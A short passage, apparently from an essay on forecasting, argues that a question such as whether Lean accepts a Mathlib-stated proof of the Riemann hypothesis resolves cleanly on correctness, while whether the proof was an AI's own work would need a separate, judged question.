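For a few problems, a question can be written so that almost nobody could dispute how it resolves. "Will Lean accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, by the end of 2026?" would have resolved yes on 21 November, the day after the announcement, without a council, a journal or a two-year wait. Forecasters would not have had to guess anybody's opinion. But the question covers only correctness, and asking whether the proof was the AI's own work would require a second question and some judges.
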